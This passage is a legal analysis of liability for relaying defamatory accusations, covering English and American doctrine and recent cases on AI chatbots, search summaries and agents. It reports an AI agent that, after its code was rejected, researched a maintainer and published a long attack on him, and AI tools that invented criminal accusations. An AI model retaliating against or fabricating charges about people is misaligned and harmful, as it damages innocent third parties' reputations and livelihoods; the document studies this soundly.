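Neutral reportage protects reports of an accusation that is news in itself. The leading American case is the Second Circuit's *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977). Some scientists had cited the society's annual bird counts as evidence that birds were thriving despite the insecticide DDT. Robert Arbib, the editor of the society's journal, wrote that the counts were rising because there were more birdwatchers, and that any "scientist" who said otherwise was "being paid to lie" or was repeating something he knew little about.

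John Devlin, a *New York Times* reporter, asked Arbib for names. Arbib got them from a colleague, Roland Clement, who stressed that he couldn't call anyone in particular a paid liar and was naming only people who had persistently misused the data. Arbib later insisted that he had passed this warning on to Devlin. Devlin denied it, and the jury evidently believed him. The *Times* left out Clement's qualification, named five scientists as the people accused of lying, and printed the denials of those Devlin could reach.

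A jury awarded three of the scientists a total of $61,000, but the Second Circuit reversed the verdict. It held that the American constitution protects accurate and disinterested reports of serious charges that a "responsible, prominent organization" makes against a public figure, even if the reporter doubts them. A publisher who endorses the charges or deliberately distorts them loses this protection.

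Other American courts have been slow to adopt neutral reportage. McCraw writes in *The Right to Republish Libel* that it had caused "contradiction and confusion" for well over a decade, and the Digital Media Law Project warns that not all states recognise it.

English judges reached a similar position, which they call reportage. In *Roberts v Gable*, the anti-fascist magazine *Searchlight* had reported that factions of the British National Party were accusing each other of stealing money collected at a rally. The magazine won, although it had not verified the accusations or asked the two claimants for comment. Lord Justice Ward held that a report qualifies if, taken as a whole, it conveys that people have made the allegations without presenting them as true. The *Daily Telegraph* lost a case brought by the politician George Galloway because it had "adopted and embellished" allegations about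 him in documents found in Baghdad. The 2013 Act keeps a version of the reportage rule. If a statement is an accurate and impartial account of a dispute involving the claimant, a court considering the public interest defence must disregard the publisher's failure to verify it.

None of this would help the buyer much. The supplier made the charge in a private message, Vale has had no chance to answer it, and there is no public dispute to report. If the supplier and Vale were openly accusing each other in the local press, a neutral account of both sides might qualify, but one giving only the supplier's side would not be impartial.

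### Distributors who don't know what they are passing on

A bookshop can't read every book it sells, so the defence of innocent dissemination protects distributors who neither knew nor should have known that they were passing on a libel.

*Vizetelly v Mudie's Select Library* (1900) shows how they can lose this protection. Mudie's lent out a book about the explorer Henry Stanley's search for Emin Pasha. The publisher had asked for copies back because the book contained a libel, but the library overlooked the request and kept lending it. The Court of Appeal held the library liable because it had been negligent. In 1999, a judge held that the internet provider Demon could not rely on the defence either, because it had left a forged and defamatory message on its server for about ten days after the victim asked for its removal.

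A buyer who has read the supplier's message and chooses to forward it is not in the position of a library, though the company that carries the buyer's email is much closer to it. Both cases are a warning to anyone who stores accusations, because a distributor that was innocent at first may no longer be innocent if it receives a withdrawal notice and doesn't act on it.

Section 10 of the 2013 Act also protects people who were not the author, editor or publisher of a statement. A court can hear a claim against them only if it isn't reasonably practicable to sue someone who was.

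### How careless does an American speaker have to be?

Under English law, the claimant generally doesn't have to prove that the speaker was careless. A speaker who took great care but got it wrong still needs a defence, such as privilege or the public interest defence that replaced *Reynolds*.

In the United States, a person suing for defamation must prove that the speaker was at fault. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of any spite. Private individuals usually need to prove only negligence, meaning that the speaker took less care than a reasonable person would have. A building inspector may well count as a public official.

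In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), which also concerned a relayed bribery charge, the U.S. Supreme Court explained what counts as reckless. In 1962 Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, gave a televised speech in which he read out union member J. D. Albin's answers to his questions. Albin had said that money had passed from the union's president to Herman Thompson, a deputy sheriff. The charge was false, and Thompson won $5,000.

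Louisiana's highest court thought St. Amant had been reckless. He had no personal knowledge of what Thompson had done, had relied on Albin's sworn statement without checking it with people at the union who might have known, and had wrongly thought he wasn't responsible because he was only quoting. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a speaker is reckless only if he "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of what he said, and that failing to investigate does not by itself show bad faith.

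A speaker can't win just by claiming to have believed the story, however. A jury may reject that claim if the speaker made the story up, relied entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call, or repeated something wildly improbable. It may also find recklessness where there were "obvious reasons to doubt" the informant or the accuracy of the report. St. Amant had known Albin for months, and Albin had sworn to his answers and seemed to be putting himself in danger by speaking out. The buyer who heard about Vale has only an allegation, perhaps from a supplier whose work Vale once failed. If the buyer knew about that failed inspection, a jury might well consider it an obvious reason for doubt.

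The Court acknowledged that its test might seem to put "a premium on ignorance". A buyer who works out that the charge is 14% likely to be true, writes this down and then tells everyone that Vale takes bribes has created evidence of serious doubts, while a buyer who never thinks about it may escape liability. The Court accepted this because it feared that a stricter rule would make people censor themselves about public officials. Justice Fortas, dissenting, thought that St. Amant had a duty to check, and that if he had checked honestly, the law should have protected him even if he got it wrong.

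Fortas's rule would have been better for people in Thompson's position, and it would still have left room for mistakes. The majority's concern is more persuasive for speech about public affairs than for a private message between two buyers. In *Edwards*, the Second Circuit did reduce one incentive not to ask questions. The scientists argued that their denials had put Devlin on notice and that he should then have investigated fully before publishing anything. The court replied that denials are too common in such disputes to show that a charge is probably false, so a reporter who asks for the other side doesn't become reckless merely by hearing a denial.

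### An email about looted art

In the summer of 1999, Robert Smith was doing repairs at the North Carolina home of Ellen Batzel, a lawyer. According to Smith, she told him that she was the granddaughter of one of Hitler's right-hand men and that she had inherited some of her paintings. He emailed her name and address to the Museum Security Network, a website and newsletter about stolen art, and said he believed hundreds of paintings in her house had been looted during the Second World War.

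Ton Cremers ran the network in his spare time while working as director of security at the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. He made small changes to the email's wording, sent it to his mailing list and put it on the website. Hundreds of museum security staff, insurance investigators and police officers read the newsletter. Batzel discovered the message months later. She said she had no Nazi ancestor and had inherited no art, and that Smith was annoyed because she had refused to show his screenplay to Hollywood contacts. She also said she had lost important clients and that the state bar association had investigated her. Cremers asked Smith for more information only after she complained. Smith stood by the story, but said he would never have sent the email if he had known Cremers would post it.

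Under the ordinary repetition rule, Cremers would have faced a serious risk of liability. But Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars anyone from treating a "provider or user" of an interactive computer service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In the Ninth Circuit's *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), two of the three judges held that this could protect Cremers, because he had used the internet to send the newsletter, and choosing and lightly editing an email did not make him one of its authors.

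However, the judges added that Cremers would have immunity only if a reasonable person in his position would have thought that Smith "provided" the email for publication online. Smith didn't subscribe to the list and had written to a different address from the one Cremers normally used for submissions, so they sent the case back to the lower court to settle that question.

Judge Gould argued in dissent that a person who chooses a message to send adds their "imprimatur" and tells readers it is worth their attention, so the message is no longer just somebody else's information. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, people could spread malicious stories without liability as long as the original author wanted them spread, as authors who want to harm someone usually do. Cremers might be liable for publishing Smith's private tip, but not for publishing a deliberate smear that had been sent in for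 publication.

The majority replied that Congress had passed Section 230 partly to overturn a ruling that made an online service liable because it moderated its message boards. All moderation involves selection, and choosing what to include is hard to distinguish from choosing what to leave out. The majority probably had the better reading of the statute. But Gould gave a more accurate description of what forwarding does, one close to Marsili's account of retweeting. A later dissent from the Ninth Circuit's refusal to rehear the case also argued that selecting and editing material before publication can count as developing it.

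No court decided whether Cremers should have realised that the email was private. Batzel had filed a second lawsuit in North Carolina, which a court dismissed because she did not pursue it. In 2005 the California court ruled that this dismissal barred her claim against Cremers, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Batzel v. Smith* (2008). By then, court mail to Smith was coming back undelivered, which shows why a claimant may prefer to sue the person who passed the accusation on.

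Retweeting is a simpler case because the original author has already published the post online. In 2022 New Hampshire's highest court held that Section 230 barred a claim by Debbie Banaian, a former teacher, against students who had retweeted a defamatory post about her (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Sharers of defamatory social media post about teacher have legal immunity*, 2022). The immunity does not cover anything the sender adds. Goldman (2022), in *Section 230 Protects Retweeting*, contrasts Banaian's case with a ruling that denied protection to someone who had added new material when sharing a tweet. Cremers had also added a sentence, saying that the FBI knew about Smith's email. Section 230 couldn't protect that sentence, but Batzel offered no evidence that it was untrue, so she couldn't sue over it.

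England has no equivalent immunity for people who forward messages. Section 5 of the 2013 Act protects a website operator who did not post the statement, but Cremers posted Smith's email himself. In England he would have had to prove that the paintings were looted or find another defence. Privilege might have covered an email to the police, or perhaps to a few specialists who trace stolen art, but it is very unlikely to have covered a public web page naming Batzel. Looted art is a matter of public interest, but Cremers would have struggled to show that he reasonably believed publishing the accusation was in the public interest, because he had asked nobody whether it was true.

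### Which ways of relaying are safer?

The five ways in which the purchasing agent might relay the charge carry different legal risks for a person who does the same.

| Way of relaying | England | United States, online |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarding verbatim | The sender must prove the charge or have another defence | Section 230 often gives immunity |
| Reporting with attribution | As above, but clear attribution makes reportage possible | Copied words may have immunity, but the sender's own words do not |
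| Summarising | As above; a summary of an official document must be fair and accurate to have privilege | Immunity becomes less likely as more of the wording is the sender's own |
| Asserting in one's own voice | As above, but without reportage | No immunity for the sender's own words; the claimant must still prove falsity and fault |
| Acting on the charge | No liability unless the action communicates the charge to others | The same |

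Section 230 gives more protection to people who forward a message verbatim than to those who reword it, however many people receive it. Someone who forwards the charge against Vale to a thousand strangers may therefore have more protection than someone who tells one colleague about it in their own words. Qualified privilege depends much more on who receives the message, as H and B do.

The careful message to the anti-corruption office would be fairly easy to defend in England, because it doesn't adopt the charge and it goes to people whose job is to investigate. In the United States, its author could expect little help from Section 230, because they wrote the message in their own words. They would have to rely on privilege and on Vale's burden of proving falsity and fault.

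## Who answers when an AI system makes or repeats an accusation

If the buyer's AI agent had sent the message about Vale, Vale could try to sue the operator who set up the agent, the developer of its language model, the platform that carried the message, or anyone who told the agent to send it. Courts have had little chance to decide which of them is liable, because the cases so far concern chatbots and search engines, where one company is both developer and operator. The systems made up nearly all the accusations in those cases.

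### OpenAI's win in Georgia

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit that did not involve the radio host Mark Walters. The summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI.

A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the judge as saying that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it makes mistakes. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that Riehl also admitted he hadn't believed the summary. The court added that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI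 nor any damage. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese round-up of such disputes, had found no report of an appeal by mid-November 2026.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, concludes from the ruling that a developer isn't automatically liable for whatever its model makes up. It also reads the court as implying that a company that takes steps to prevent such errors can never have acted with actual malice. Such a rule would go too far, since a company could take every general precaution and still ignore a letter about a specific falsehood.

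The ruling depends heavily on the fact that Riehl saw the warnings and was sceptical. If an AI agent had requested the summary and sent it to other agents, they might have received the accusation without the warnings, which can be left out of a message as easily as any other hedge.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says its AI tools made about him between August and October that year. Many were accusations of serious crimes, including sexual assault. Starbuck says the tools invented both the accusations and the sources they cited, and Google does not argue that any of the statements are true.

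On 24 July, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and decide only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Google had agreed to assume, for its motion, that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether claims based on it are viable.

Starbuck had to allege that someone other than himself received the statements. He described two people who had approached him about things Google's AI had told them. He also relied on the AI's own statement, as he reports it, that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he couldn't accuse the AI of constant falsehoods and then trust it on this. Adams replied that the figure might be right, and that she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour. The figure is nearly worthless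 as evidence, because it is an unverified claim from a source both sides consider unreliable. But it helped Starbuck reach the stage where he can request Google's records.

Google also relied on the Georgia ruling. Adams pointed out that the Georgia court had decided after seeing the evidence, while she had no record of which warnings Google's users saw. Delaware law also doesn't require the recipient to have believed the statement.

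The parties agreed, for the purposes of the motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind. This is difficult if no employee read the statement before it went out. Starbuck's best answer is that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams hadn't seen the letters, but thought it possible that they had identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have acted. It is not yet settled who at Google those people are.

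Google's spokesperson said the claims mostly concern errors that the company "addressed in 2023" in Bard, an older chatbot, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. But Starbuck is suing over the statements from 2025, so Bard's errors are only background to the case.

### A solar company that lost customers

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may be able to prove that readers believed a false accusation and that it lost money as a result, which Walters could not. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that, according to the company's complaint, former customers said they had read in Google searches that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The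 state had never sued it. The complaint also says that none of the pages Google cited mentioned such a lawsuit, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*. Wolf River puts its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million.

No court has yet ruled on the merits of the case. Google moved it to federal court, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota's courts on 9 January 2026 because Google had asked for the move too late, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports. 報新聞 had found no later ruling on the merits by mid-November.

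### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

When people typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, anyone who accepted the suggestion could see an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes and places above the search results. One overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publisher to unconnected companies and included advice on what to do about the supposed scam. The overview cited a law firm's warning about a different business, and that warning didn't mention the publisher.

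On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich I ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026). Vetrugno (2026) remarks in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary. In Germany, a search engine normally has to act against somebody else's page only once it learns of an obvious violation. The Munich court treated the overview as Google's own statement because Google's AI had organised and evaluated the material in its own words, and had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

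Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker is normally still liable for a statement that readers could have disproved by further research, and that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Google has made a similar argument in an Illinois case, telling the judge that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from believing that overviews convey facts, according to Mealey's, in *Google* (2026). Yet Security Management reports that after the Munich ruling, Google told reporters that it works to ensure that "the overwhelming majority of responses provide accurate information". If overviews are that accurate, it is hard to see why users should disbelieve them.

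The publisher had complained before going to court. On 2 February its lawyers sent Google a letter, also by email. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court left open whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained. Once someone did, Google should have compared the text with its sources, which it could do without contacting the owners of those pages.

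The court also worried that if Google weren't liable, the publisher would have nobody it could successfully sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the accusations.

The ruling is narrower than some accounts suggest. It is an interim order to stop, which doesn't require proof of fault and awards no compensation, and Google has said it will appeal. The court said that Google could in principle rely on freedom of expression, although Security Management reports that AI statements have no free speech protection. The court gave that freedom less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and the opinion rested on false facts.

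### Invented accusations and repeated ones

Walters, Starbuck and Wolf River all complain of accusations that no human had made. The message about Vale is different because the purchasing agent may report exactly what it received. Courts have hardly considered whether a company is liable when its AI system accurately repeats someone else's false accusation.

Part of the Munich judgment reaches much the same result as the repetition rule, under which naming a source doesn't prove the charge. Some of the claims in the overview, such as that the publisher kept demanding money from customers who had paid, may have come from online reviews. The court held that reviews by unknown users didn't show that the claims were true, and that neither Google nor its AI had checked them. It also held that Google had made the claims its own by rewording them.

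A few days later, the Regional Court of Berlin II took a different approach in LG Berlin II (2026), a trademark case. A perfume company objected to AI texts that pointed shoppers to cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the court did not treat the texts as Google's own commercial communication, because they reflected the ordinary search results and linked each statement to one. Trademark liability depends on whether a company used a brand to sell its own goods, so the decision may not apply to accusations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin court's approach and questions whether merely combining information in fluent prose should make a provider responsible for it.

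In the United States, liability may depend on Section 230, which protects those who pass on information that someone else provided. When a model invents an accusation, nobody else has provided it, so the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, treats AI-generated content as outside the statute. A company whose chatbot quotes a customer's review word for word has a much better argument for immunity. Paraphrases, which make up most of what AI agents send one another, fall somewhere between the two.

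There is a good reason to be stricter about accusations an AI system invents than about those it repeats. Someone a customer falsely accuses can at least try to sue the customer, while the victim of an invented accusation has only the company to sue. But this reason is much weaker when the original accuser is anonymous, as the reviewers in Munich were, or when nobody can trace the story, as may be true of Vale's.

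The check that the Munich court expected of Google has the same limit. Comparing an output with its sources will catch a lawsuit that the system made up, but it will miss a false charge that appears in the sources. A purchasing agent that accurately repeated the supplier's lie about Vale would pass that check every time.

### An agent's attack on a programmer

The systems in these cases answered questions from users. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an accusation by itself. It had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, had rejected the code. The agent then researched him and posted an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog.

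The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and The Shamblog, Shambaugh's blog, reproduces their account. They described the project as a kind of social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, and the operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything it did. The operator said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. Most of their messages were a few words long, and when the agent reported a comment, they usually told it "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, they told it to act more professionally. They left it running for six days.

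They also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, stop hedging and not "stand down" when it was right. It also had rules against being obnoxious and leaking private information, along with the line "Everything else is fair game." It contained no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since people usually need elaborate tricks to make a model misbehave.

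Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction. The blog posts, comments and code all appeared within one 59-hour stretch, too quickly for a person to have done the research, and the agent later posted an apology, which a troll would have had little reason to write. He sees a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack. The operator is anonymous, the personality file could be fake, and the only activity logs are on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. He gives the remaining 5% to a human pretending to be an agent.

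Whatever the odds of each explanation, a person should answer to Shambaugh. If the agent acted alone, the operator was careless in letting it publish unsupervised. If the operator ordered the attack, they did it deliberately, and if there was no agent, a person wrote it. How much blame that person deserves varies a great deal across these cases.

Shambaugh was then the subject of a second false report. The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the incident that included quotations from him that an AI tool had made up. This time it was clear whom to complain to, because the site had published the article under its own name. Its editor publicly retracted the article because of the false quotations.

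### Operator, developer, platform or instigator?

It seems fair to hold people responsible for harm according to how well they could have foreseen it, prevented it and put it right. For MJ Rathbun's attack, the comparison looks like this:

| Candidate | Foresee | Prevent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Knew that an opinionated agent was publishing unsupervised | Could have required approval for posts about named people | Could have removed the post and stopped the agent |
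| Model developers | Knew that agents can behave badly, but not that this one would | Could have trained models to refuse such attacks | Could improve later models, but not edit the post |
| Platform | Had little warning before a complaint | Would have had to screen everything users posted | Could remove the post or suspend the account |
| Person who ordered the attack, if anyone did | Knew exactly what would happen | Only had to refrain from asking | Could have told readers that the attack was unfair |

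The operator is most to blame unless someone else told the agent to make the accusation. Not knowing what the agent would do is a poor excuse, because the operator chose to tell it not to ask them. An operator can see that an agent with a blog and a combative personality may eventually write something nasty about someone, even without predicting the victim or the wording.

American law may not hold an operator liable for an agent's false accusation against a public figure if the operator never reads what the agent publishes. The *St. Amant* test requires serious doubts about the truth of a statement, and an operator who hasn't read the statement has none, so the test would give operators a reason not to check. The negligence standard suits these cases better because it depends on what a careful operator would have done.

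Developers bear more responsibility when they also run the service, as Google does with its overviews. Google chose to place a summary above the search results, and it can compare each summary with the linked pages and change the system. A developer that only supplies a model to an anonymous hobbyist has much less control. But if its model regularly turns "reportedly paid" into "paid", the developer can fix the error once for everybody, while thousands of operators would each have to notice it.

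Being told about an accusation changes the position of everyone who might have to answer for it. Before Starbuck's letters, people at Google could say they knew nothing about the statements, which became much harder afterward. But a rule that makes companies act only after a complaint doesn't help people who never learn of the accusation, and Vale may be one of them. Wolf River found out because customers told it why they had cancelled.

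The person who gives the instruction is most to blame when they know the accusation is false. In the Harasha test, the researcher invented the accusation and pressed Ash to spread it. Had she done this to a real person, she would have deserved most of the blame. That wouldn't have excused the operators who let Ash email its entire list based on one message, or necessarily made them less to blame.

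An agent can't take any of this blame off the humans, because it has no money to pay damages and nothing to lose. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mentions that Delaware officials unveiled a plan in July 2026 to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. Under that plan, Vale could sue such a firm, but would gain little if it had no assets or insurance.

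### A chain of agents with different operators

Suppose the supplier's agent writes that a contractor "reportedly" paid Vale. The purchasing agent shortens this to "Vale takes bribes", and a third company's agent then adds Vale to a public list of corrupt inspectors. All three operators contributed to the harm. The supplier sent hearsay to a buyer who couldn't investigate it, the purchasing agent's operator let the agent remove the doubt, and the third company published the result.

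Each operator can apply the Munich court's check to its own agent by comparing the messages the agent received with those it sent. If everyone keeps their messages, the comparison shows where "reportedly" disappeared. It also stops the purchasing agent's operator from blaming the supplier for a certainty the supplier never expressed.

Dividing the damage equally among the operators would be a mistake, because each would have less reason to check an accusation as the chain grew longer. Suppose a false accusation will do 12 units of harm, and any one operator could stop it with a check that takes effort equivalent to 1 unit. If four operators share the damage, each expects to bear 3 units, so the check is worth making. If twenty share it, each expects to bear only 0.6, and a self-interested operator will skip the check.

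The repetition rule avoids this by holding each speaker responsible for what they publish. The third company can't reduce its liability for the public list by pointing to the two operators before it. But if each operator in a chain of twenty had to answer for all 12 units, all twenty might pay for the same check when one would have been enough. Passing on a record of the check reduces that waste, as long as later operators can trust it.

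Operators may also have to pass a correction back up the chain. If Vale complains to the third company, that company can take Vale off the list and tell the purchasing agent's operator, which can tell the supplier. This works only if each operator is easy to reach. Google's email reply delayed the publisher in Munich, and a chain with twenty complaint forms would delay Vale far longer.

Löhr's responsibility gap may still arise in a chain if every operator was careful and the falsehood got through anyway. Vale would then have been harmed, though nobody was at fault. An order to correct the record, like the one in Munich, would still make sense because it doesn't depend on blame.

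### What developers tell their models

Developers also try to prevent harm through written rules for their models. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to treat instructions in emails, documents and search results as information, not orders. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec contain a similar rule. An agent that follows this rule won't denounce Vale just because a supplier's message tells it to. But the message also contains a claim, and a rule about whose orders to follow doesn't settle whether the agent should repeat that claim.

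Under both documents, the models should also be open about uncertainty. Anthropic's also forbids Claude to create false impressions through selective emphasis or misleading implication, which should rule out innuendo that the agent has no reason to believe. These rules mainly protect the reader. Vale benefits more from the instructions for Claude to weigh harm to third parties, including how likely, severe and reversible it is and how many people it affects. This weighing is close to comparing pB with (1 − p)H.

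The 2025 versions of the Model Spec also tell OpenAI's models not to disclose private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. This rule would help Vale if the story were about an old conviction that nobody needs to know about. It is less clear that the rule covers a false charge about how a public official does their job.

An operator's instructions can conflict with the guidance in both documents. MJ Rathbun's personality file included the instruction "Stop hedging", which is close to the opposite. A developer can let operators choose a blunt style and still train the model to keep "nobody has checked this" in any sentence that accuses a named person. If the developer lets operators switch off that caveat, it shares responsibility with the operators who do.
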